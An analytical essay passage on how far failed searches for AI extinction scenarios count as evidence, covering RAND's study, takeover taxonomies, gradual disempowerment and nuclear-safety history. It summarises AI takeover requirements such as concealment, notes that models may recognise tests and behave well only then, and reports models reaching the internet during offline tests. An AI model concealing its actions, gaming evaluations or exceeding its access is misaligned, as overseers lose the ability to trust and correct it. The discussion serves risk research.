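Yudkowsky's supporters often use Stockfish to make the same point as the AlphaGo example. Stockfish is a chess program that is sure to beat a human opponent with moves that spectators can't predict. MIRI's essay adds that a novice doesn't understand why a grandmaster moved a particular piece. If a novice sees no winning plan for the grandmaster, that is no evidence against one, because the novice would see none whether or not there was one. In Bayes' rule, P(N, given R) and P(N, given not R) are then both close to 100%.

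The comparison shows that failing to find a scenario can be worthless as evidence, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to win. Spectators expect Stockfish to win because of its past results. Under the usual rating system, which is based on such results, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available game points. AI has no comparable rating against humanity because there are no past results to calculate one from.

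Critics also doubt that the situation resembles chess. A chess game has two players with opposite goals and a fixed rule for who has won. Advanced AI might arrive as many systems with different goals, and people are divided too. Some of those systems might have no goals that require beating humanity. An AI might also "win" by gaining more resources than people have, yet leave them alone.

Defenders make the broader claim that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Climatologists can say something useful about the climate of 2100, though no forecaster can predict the weather two months ahead. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction even when they can hardly observe the intermediate stages. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 0.5⁶⁰, or about one in a billion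 billion.

In each of these examples, a tested theory predicts the same outcome for almost any path events might take. Such theories usually predict something about the path as well. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, and people who correctly predicted millions of COVID-19 infections within five months also had a figure for the second month. A theory of AI catastrophe that predicted nothing before the catastrophe would be unusual, and hard to test until it was too late.

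Defenders can cite Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed from the example of birds that humans would fly, long before anyone had a working design. But his reasoning supported only the claim that flight was possible, and gave no basis for estimating the probability of an aeroplane by a given date. Critics of Yudkowsky often grant that dangerous superintelligence is possible in this sense, and reject the claim that it will very probably kill everyone this century.

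### The same demand made of optimists

If failing to find a story of extinction counts against extinction, the same should hold for survival. Cappelen and colleagues used survival stories to calculate a risk, but people can also use them to challenge those who expect survival. In one online discussion of arguments against AI risk, a participant suggested going through the hopeful scenarios and collecting the obstacles to each. Another thought that a hopeful story should end in a world where catastrophe has become extremely unlikely, not just one where nothing terrible has happened yet.

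MIRI's essay warns optimists against relying at all on stories in which things go well. A plausible-sounding one is "almost always possible", so being able to write one is no reason to expect that outcome. Hackers might decide not to attack a bank, but no security consultant would plan on it. The essay recommends asking what will happen if the world continues from its present state without convenient miracles.

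This is good advice, but it applies equally to pessimists, who can almost always write a plausible-sounding story in which things go badly. Under the loose standard in the table, neither story moves the estimate much. "No convenient miracles" is also hard to apply fairly, because people disagree about what counts as a miracle. The essay's author thinks the world could not realistically coordinate a quick response to a rogue AI. The sceptic in the *AGI Ruin* discussion thought the AI would be the one gambling, since it would have to get its robots built in time without anyone noticing.

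Failing to find a survival scenario is somewhat weaker evidence than failing to find an extinction scenario, unless AI would move too fast for people to react. Extinction by a hostile AI would need a workable plan, even if only the AI knew it, whereas survival can come from many small reactions that nobody planned. People have often survived a danger without anyone having described beforehand how they would. For example, the world avoided nuclear war for the 75 years after 1950, though a writer that year might well have failed to give a convincing account of how it would.

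### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The most systematic attempt to answer the sceptics' question is the RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three were sceptical about AI catastrophe. They doubted that probability forecasts were much use to policymakers and looked for scenarios instead.

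They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. One good scenario would refute this hypothesis. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could succeed if it tried, not whether it would try. They examined three tools an AI might use. The table combines Vermeer's account with the passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

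| Tool | RAND's verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few weapons for so large and scattered a population |
| Engineered pandemics | Could not tell whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive the outbreak |
| Deliberate heating of the climate with potent industrial gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Making enough of the gases without anyone noticing |

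The conclusion about nuclear weapons is the strongest because it depends more on physical limits than on the researchers' imagination. Vermeer's team considered an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. They concluded that the explosions could not reach everyone, that the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. A smarter AI could not overcome these limits with the same warheads, although one that controlled factories might build more.

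The pandemic verdict shows how many people a disaster must kill to cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster that left fewer than 5,000 survivors would have to spare less than one person in a million. The AI would have to keep hunting for people who had isolated themselves, even as the power stations and data centres it depended on were failing.

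On climate, the report calls its own scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". RAND set out to show that no route to extinction could be described, but it came close to describing one and left another open. People who cite the study as evidence against extinction can therefore fairly claim that every route looked immensely difficult, but not that RAND looked for a route and found none.

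Vermeer's team also identified four things that an AI would need for any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

They concluded that the attempt would fail unless the AI had all four. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that has them all, perhaps by accident. The list of requirements is more useful than the verdicts for reducing the risk, because people can watch for each one or deny it to an AI.

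According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's AI can't cause humanity to lose control. It would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Several of these abilities match RAND's requirements. But Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

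People as well as AI affect how hard the second requirement would be to meet. MIRI's essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI. One checks every trade the AI recommends, and the other follows its advice without checking. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm can make many more trades and much more money, and competition pushes others to copy it. The essay argues that people will hand over important systems in this way, without any AI having to seize them.

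People may also be unwilling to take control back. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned of lost output and danger to life, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. A tribute is a much weaker reason for a shutdown than an emergency would be, so the story shows only that switching off a system is more harmful when people depend on it. That still weakens one of the constraints RAND was counting on.

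### Losing control before dying out

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to inform the public about such risks, objected to the study soon after it appeared. It argued first that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to using nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate, and that three researchers could not expect to guess the plans of something much more intelligent than they were.

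This is the searcher problem again. It weakens any overall conclusion that AI could not kill everyone, but not the conclusion about nuclear weapons, which rests on the physical limits of that one method. RAND acknowledged that a capable enemy might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. A study that judges each method separately can miss this danger.

The Observatory's more important objection was that RAND had started with extinction rather than with how an AI could gain control. Conquerors use enough force to make further resistance look pointless, and seldom kill a country's whole population. In May 1940, the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control of humanity by similar means could then take as long as it liked to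 do everything else, including causing extinction if it wanted that.

The percentage makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their country and could have bombed other cities, and the occupation ended after five years. An AI would need an equivalent of that army, so RAND's requirement that it control physical systems would still apply. A reader of the Observatory's reply added that losing control would not make nuclear weapons more powerful, and that the Observatory was criticising RAND for not answering a question RAND hadn't asked.

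Both points are fair, but the objection still holds against anyone who uses the study to estimate existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of human control. RAND's main reasons for doubt are that people are numerous and scattered and that some would always be left. These are reasons to expect survivors, but much weaker reasons to expect that humans would stay in control.

Vermeer also draws a policy conclusion that the study doesn't support. He argues that stopping AI development would make sense only if people cared little about its benefits, and that society shouldn't give those up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". Whether the benefits are worth the risk depends on the size of the risk, which Vermeer's team decided at the outset not to estimate. Showing that extinction would be difficult doesn't establish how large the risk is.

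### Who would do it, and how

Two months after RAND's report, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) answered the same question differently in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to reply to people who hear warnings about extinction and ask, "But how?" They sort events that kill all or almost all humans by who intended to kill: states, institutions, individuals, an AI, or nobody. They count an event as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people and the killing spread.

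Any such event belongs to at least one of the five categories, and assigning it to the first one that fits prevents double counting. Critch and Tsimerman tell only one story for each category, so their stories leave out the many other ways such an event could happen.

| Who intends to kill | The story | What it leaves largely unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots become the main workers, consumers and voters, farmland goes to machines, and people starve | Why so many countries would give robots political power |
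| States | Automated defences answer each border violation with a larger attack until war is worldwide | Why leaders everywhere would fail to stop it |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one of them releases deadly pathogens | How the disease reaches almost everyone |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works | What the attack consists of |
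| AI | An AI that runs a social network obtains a copy of a more general AI, and together they take over the internet | How they take it over |

The last column shows what a sceptic would question. In the story about individuals, the plotters solve every problem by practising in a simulation, which skips the difficulties that RAND studied. In the story about AI, one system takes over the internet because another asks it to. Critch and Tsimerman are much more specific about who might cause a catastrophe and why than about how, whereas RAND examined the means and set motives aside, so a reader who wants to know whether a route to catastrophe exists needs both kinds of analysis.

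The two studies conflict on one point, whether extinction requires intent. RAND concluded that extinction through its three tools would not be plausible unless somebody intended it, and Vermeer stresses that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. In Critch and Tsimerman's first story, nobody sets out to kill anyone. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, people no longer have the money or votes to object, and most of them starve. RAND's conclusion may well be correct for weapons and gases, but it can't be extended to a route that uses neither.

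Critch and Tsimerman attach no probabilities to their stories and don't argue that any of them is likely. They hope that describing the possibilities in public will build support for preventing them. By the loose standard, they have met the sceptics' challenge five times, but that alone should hardly change anyone's estimate. The collection is good at showing which areas an earlier search left out. It has gaps too, because it excludes falling birth rates and any loss of control that leaves most people alive.

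### The same question in a safety review

AI companies argue from a failed search when they assess their own systems. They look for signs that a model has dangerous goals, find none that are serious enough, and conclude that such goals are unlikely. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. The term means seriously wrong goals that affect a model's behaviour generally and that the company has not noticed. One supporting claim is that Anthropic's own assessment of its models makes such misalignment unlikely.

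METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but did not repeat the search. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

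If Anthropic's assessment would often miss dangerous goals, finding none should barely change the estimate. Reassurance then has to come from elsewhere, such as the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". If so, they could do less harm in secret whatever their goals were. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons also rests on limited means, but for AI this reassurance lasts only until the models improve.

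Anthropic names several ways its search could fail. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and they might recognise tests more often. A model that knows it is being tested can behave well whatever its goals are, so good behaviour would be about as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

This possibility also affects how separate pieces of evidence combine. The report bases its "very unlikely" on four weaker claims, each that hidden misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose two checks would each miss a dangerous model half the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 25% of the time. If both fail whenever the model recognises a test, both will miss it 50% of the time, so the second check adds nothing.

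Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that shows how a careful effort can miss something by looking in the wrong place. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find out whether its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a fourth in another set of transcripts in which the model had been online.

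Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude, the company's AI model, reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding the known cases again helps estimate the scan's miss rate. If the scan missed half of all such incidents, it would have had only a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. But the miss rate may be higher for any cases that remain. All four known cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, and earlier searches had already found them, so they may be easier to spot. In a fairer test, someone outside the search team would hide new cases among the transcripts and count how many the team finds. Nobody can test scenario writers this way, because that would require knowing a real route to extinction in advance.

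## Sudden disasters and slow, complex ones

People studying how humanity could end often look for a weapon, as RAND did when it chose nuclear bombs, pandemics and industrial gases. Some critics think scenarios encourage this because a story usually needs someone who acts, a sequence of events and an ending. A takeover by one superintelligent AI provides all of these, while decades of weak institutions, fragile power grids and public mistrust may provide none. These critics argue that writers therefore choose, and readers believe, stories with one cause and a sudden climax, and that both underrate disasters produced by many interacting failures.

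Even if people neglect slow disasters, the story form may not be the reason. Sudden disasters may deserve more attention because they leave less time to respond. Some definitions of catastrophe also exclude slow disasters. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event".

Slowness and complexity are different things, though critics also tend to treat them as one. A disaster with a single cause can unfold slowly, and many causes can combine within a week.

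### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object to the "event-focus" of research on existential risk. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society likely to succumb, and exposure is how much the two meet. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city's buildings can collapse and the city is in an earthquake zone. Nobody has units for these factors, so the formula that multiplies them is more a guide to thinking than a calculation. It still suggests that modest improvements compound. Cutting each factor by a fifth, for example, would nearly halve the risk, since 0.8³ is about 0.51.

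Many of their examples are vulnerabilities that would not appear on a list of hazards. The world depends on a few staple crops, so an engineered crop disease could do enormous damage. Centralised, uniform power grids could fail in a solar storm. Governments maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose. For example, they keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false, because readiness is supposed to deter an attack.

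Assessing one hazard at a time can also hide side effects. Liu and colleagues imagine AI surveillance that catches people trying to engineer a pandemic. In a scenario that covers only the pandemic, the surveillance would be a success. But the same technology could help a dictatorship find its opponents, or reveal where a rival hides its nuclear weapons and so undermine deterrence.

Liu and colleagues call slow, complex disasters "boring" because past civilisations often declined slowly. They suggest that indirect routes may be more probable than spectacular ones, but give no estimate. It is difficult to show that a collapse would be permanent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite an earlier argument that a collapse without eventual recovery is possible but extremely improbable.

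### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to AI. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt disaster. In an "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and hackers can enter homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate on repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

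This story about slow risk still has a sudden climax, and a newspaper would probably blame the cyberattack. The trigger matters because slow changes can leave a system unable to survive a shock it could once have absorbed. Suppose ten power lines share a city's load equally. If each runs at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other nine rise to 89% and the lights stay on. If each runs at 95%, the same failure pushes the others to about 106%, and they fail too. The increase from 80% to 95% makes a blackout more likely, even though nobody loses power while it happens.

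Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread worldwide, but it gives little support to the idea that their effects would be permanent, because most of the disrupted economies recovered.

### How institutions could stop needing people

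*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that might happen without a triggering event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

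Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Competition pushes firms to stop checking AI's decisions, as in MIRI's example of two investment firms. People see less point in training for jobs that AI may soon do, which gives employers another reason to automate. As people earn less, their spending has less influence on what the economy produces, and strikes and boycotts become less effective.

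A government that can tax AI profits depends less on its citizens' incomes. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their people. If the government also automates its police and army, there may be no officers or soldiers left to refuse an unjust order. As AI produces more of what people read and watch, and provides more of their companionship, people may also find it harder to organise.

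Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little say in anything. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

Some parts of a slow disaster are easy to dramatise, such as a factory dismissing its last worker, but the loss of control is harder. Suppose people's share of important decisions falls by 5% a year. It drops below half in year 14 and below a tenth in year 45, but no year looks much different from the one before, so a writer who wants a turning point has to invent one.

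The process also requires no scheme by any person or AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps routes to AI catastrophe, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. But its flowchart follows one chain, from widespread AI to lost jobs to people who can't meet their basic needs. A single chain can't easily show how changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, which is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

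Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such accounts leave out people who fight back. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse, but hardly any that makes them better. Jedlička points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways, which makes one worldwide outcome less likely.

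These examples are good evidence that people would resist, but not that they would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make revolt harder. The differences between countries are a stronger objection. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would push every state to adopt AI. The objection therefore depends largely on whether a country that kept people in charge could still defend itself and support itself economically.

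### What people write and what researchers expect

The evidence that writers favour sudden disasters is thin. In one version of Dakara and Pfau's index of AI stories, the two posts with the most votes from LessWrong users (432 and 409) describe AI takeovers. The third, with 285 votes, is about many companies' AI systems gradually crowding people out. The votes measure what one forum's users liked, and three posts are a very small sample.

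*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) observes that many proposed scenarios assume AI at least as capable as people, and so leave out harm from weaker systems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people expect it to come from "rogue AI" rather than from slow harms that accumulate. Both claims are informed impressions of the literature, and neither is supported by a count.

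Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers to compare several kinds of catastrophe directly. In August 2020 they contacted 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among these scenarios and "other":

- a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world
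- many AIs that developers accidentally trained to seek influence turn on humanity
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future
- developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans
- somebody deliberately misuses AI

The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The organisers noted that the fast takeover by one AI had received far more scrutiny than the rest, so the amount written about each scenario did not match how likely researchers thought it was. Most respondents (69%) had also lowered their probability for the fast takeover since their first year in the field.

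However, the choice of options may have affected the answers. The averages for the five scenarios were 15% to 18%, close to the one-sixth each option would get if everyone had split the probability evenly, although most individuals didn't, and 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Only the third scenario was clearly slow. If the organisers had offered three slow scenarios and one sudden one, slow scenarios might have received a larger share, just as people judged the causes of car trouble differently when researchers removed branches from the fault tree.

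More recent answers don't show a preference for sudden disasters either. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to choose, from 24 risks, the three that most worried them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, but concentration of power, disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality were among the next most common choices, at 21.6% to 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, a slow and widespread problem, ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th when specialists rated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may seem more salient. If so, salience can raise concern about slow dangers as well as sudden ones. The question was about harm in general, though, so the ranking might differ for existential catastrophe.

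No published study appears to have measured the alleged bias directly. Experiments show that people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, but that is different from comparing sudden disasters with slow, complex ones. Researchers could describe the same catastrophe to separate groups, once as caused by a named AI and once as caused by competition among many companies, and ask each group how probable it is. To find out which description misleads people, the researchers would have to use accidents whose frequency is known, such as factory fires with one cause or several.

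### Complex failures told as stories

The simplest reply to the charge is that people have told such stories. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the idea that AI will be better at pursuing goals people can easily measure than at pursuing what they really want. An AI meant to reduce crime may instead reduce reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints. Companies that maximise profit come to manipulate their customers. People get richer for a while and may never agree that anything has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

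His second story ends with a "bang". Some AI systems make themselves useful in order to gain influence. When a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves society too weak to recover from their failure, the systems stop cooperating. As in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the slow part makes the sudden part possible.

Readers can still simplify a complicated story. One commenter complained that a Vox article seemed to overlook that the AIs in Christiano's stories would control the armies. Another worried that readers would remember one vivid story and think it was the only danger.

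Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in three versions that all end the same way. In the first, software takes over managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, faster than banks and regulators can follow. They sell people cheap goods until nobody can shut them down, then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate and keep up with the companies.

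Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going. Similarly, blocking one version of the scenario may not reduce the total risk. Suppose the three versions are mutually exclusive and each has a 1% chance, for a total of 3%. If a ban on AI managers makes companies automate engineers first, the first version's 1% moves to the second, and the total is still 3%. Reducing the competitive pressure might lower all three probabilities.

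Competition explains why companies automate, but not why their machines stop serving people. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully, and that AI would have a reason to keep the air breathable for them. Critch answers that the companies' real goals are opaque results of training, so the story still depends on AI with the wrong goals, as *AI 2027* does. Without that assumption, the story needs a kind of damage that hurts everyone but that no single company gains by stopping.

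Complex accounts can also be so vague that nothing would count against them. Kulveit and colleagues say that growth and apparent prosperity might conceal a loss of influence. A crisis would fit their account too, and if every outcome fits, observing one does not help us judge whether the account is true. Kasirzadeh answers a similar complaint by calling complexity an advantage because it directs attention to thresholds and warning signs, but she does not say where the thresholds are.

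Kulveit and colleagues do better by proposing measurements, such as labour's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular content people still create. If AI did most of the work and labour still received about 60% of national income, their account would lose support. The test must allow for timing, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and collapse only when automation is nearly complete.

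### Whether totals avoid the problem

An aggregate probability, like a story, can neglect slow and complex routes to catastrophe. A respondent who hears "AI catastrophe" probably pictures a particular scenario, and if that is a sudden takeover, their estimate may leave out most other routes. Readers who see only the number can't tell which scenario the respondent had in mind.

Deadlines can also exclude slow disasters. Suppose people permanently lose control of their institutions in 2090 and the last people die in 2150. In a question about extinction by 2100, this would count as survival, while a plague that killed everyone in 2099 would count as extinction. A question about existential catastrophe should include the loss of control in 2090, but forecasters might not agree that it had happened. Organisers who want to include slow disasters have to define the point of no return as well as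 the final outcome.

### One catastrophe with two causes

Another weakness of dividing a total by cause is that the figure for each cause depends on where the analyst puts catastrophes with joint causes. Suppose this century has a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI alone, a 1% chance of one from a nuclear war in which AI plays no part, and a 2% chance of one from a nuclear war that happens only because of a faulty AI warning system. If no two of these can both occur, the total is 4% whether the analyst counts the third case under AI or nuclear war.

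| Where the analyst counts the joint case | AI | Nuclear war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under every cause it needed | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Only under a cause that would have been enough alone | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Under whatever did the killing | 1% | 3% | 4% |

The first method counts the joint catastrophe twice, and the second leaves it out. Organisers can easily leave it out when they question specialists separately, because the AI specialists may classify it as a nuclear war and the nuclear specialists may classify it as an AI failure.

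The third method gives the right total, but it could lead a government to think that making AI safe would remove one percentage point of risk, when it would remove three. Getting rid of nuclear weapons would also remove three, and doing both would remove four. The same difficulty arises with Liu and colleagues' formula. If a disaster needs a hazard, a vulnerability and exposure, removing any one of them prevents it, so there is no correct way to divide the risk among them.

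Such cases may be common. Grey and Segerie report that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks in one catalogue don't fit into a single category. To avoid double counting, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told respondents not to count a gradual loss of influence under the third scenario if either kind of AI takeover also occurred. A slow decline that ended in a takeover therefore counted only as a takeover, which favoured the sudden scenarios. The organisers later listed the overlap between scenarios as a limitation of the survey.

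A safer procedure is to ask for the total first, then ask how far it would fall if each cause were absent. In the example, the total would be 4%, and removing either cause would lower it by three percentage points. Every catastrophe in the example involves at least one of the two causes, so the overlap is 3% + 3% − 4% = 2%.

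## The risk that no listed scenario covers

Some of the risk may come from routes that nobody has thought of, although in a made-up example the analyst can stipulate that every catastrophe involves AI or nuclear war. If the figures for the listed routes are right and the routes don't overlap, the sum of those figures is a lower bound on the aggregate probability, because the unlisted risk can't be negative. If some of the figures are too high, the sum may exceed the aggregate probability.

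Readers can't tell from a list of scenarios how much risk it omits. Suppose two lists each contain ten routes with a total probability of 3%. The first is complete, while the second leaves out an eleventh route with a probability of 5%. A reader couldn't tell from the lists which one was incomplete. Their length wouldn't help either, since a long list may reflect a thorough search or a subject with many ways to fail.

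Comparing lists made by separate teams can roughly indicate how many routes to existential catastrophe both have missed. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second. If two teams each list 20 routes and 10 appear on both lists, each team has found half of the other's routes, which suggests that each has found about half of all routes. There would then be about 40 in total, with 10 on neither list. But teams with the same training tend to miss the same routes, which makes the estimate too low. The method also doesn't measure how much risk the missing routes carry, which could be almost none of the total or most of it.

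### A list that events tested

Nuclear power is one of the few fields in which analysts listed the routes to a disaster before it had happened and later saw it happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to screen thousands of accident paths for those that contributed most to the risk of a core meltdown. They estimated the total probability of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) and thought this could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year.

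According to the study's summary, there was no way to prove that the list of accidents was complete, but a missing accident was unlikely to change the overall risk much. The best reason it gave was that a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and engineers understood what could melt it. They could therefore work backwards from overheated fuel to whatever might stop the cooling, instead of trying to imagine every accident.

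Existential risk has no such bottleneck, because a pandemic, an AI takeover and a permanent tyranny don't share a physical step from which an analyst could work backwards. RAND's four requirements come closest to one, but they apply only to an AI that sets out to exterminate humanity by the means RAND examined.

### The 1978 review

The Commission asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. The panel included both critics and defenders of it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They considered a factor of five too small but had no better figure to offer.

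Some of the faults the panel found made the risk look too high and others made it look too low. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, which made a meltdown look likelier than it was. It also dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once, which made a meltdown look less likely. The panel also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

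Lewis and colleagues thought it impossible in principle to list every scenario. They thought it important to be able to show that the omissions were small, and counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. They had to look beyond the list to judge whether any such omission existed, and nobody had found one in the three years since the study appeared. The operating record was less helpful because it was too short. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, but there would still have been a 37% chance of that record if the true rate had been 1 in 300 per reactor-year, nearly 70 times the study's figure.

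The panel therefore also considered precursors, meaning partial failures like those Hellman looked for in Concorde's tyres. If the list had missed a common route to meltdown, its early stages should have started to appear. None had, with the possible exception of an accident at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the total by a small factor, but not by ten. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that the risk from such a complex system was far below the limit set by experience.

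An industry review was more confident. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study's results were at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and were probably quite pessimistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sided with Lewis. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission as saying it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. In a history published by the Commission, a former official recalls that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", who became wary of using the method at all.

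### Three Mile Island and the later record

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators had stopped. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling.

The study had identified all three kinds of failure (unplanned shutdowns, small coolant leaks and human error) as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and rules did not reflect this.

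The accident was better evidence for the study's list of scenarios than for its estimate of their total probability. If the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%. If it was 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's stated range, the chance was about 12%. One accident can't show that the estimate was wrong, but it makes a higher figure more plausible.

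The method had already proved useful for ranking risks. In one type of reactor, the biggest contributor to meltdown risk that the study found was a problem with a check valve, and by 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors. An engineer who doesn't know whether the total risk is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000 may still know which valve to fix first, because the ranking stays correct if every figure on the list is too low by the same factor.

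The total can now be tested against more operating experience. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in roughly 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The events are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which can count as one event or three because three reactors were damaged. The observed rate is therefore between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, or 4 to 10 times the 1975 estimate. Only the lower end of that range falls within the 1975 study's factor of five.

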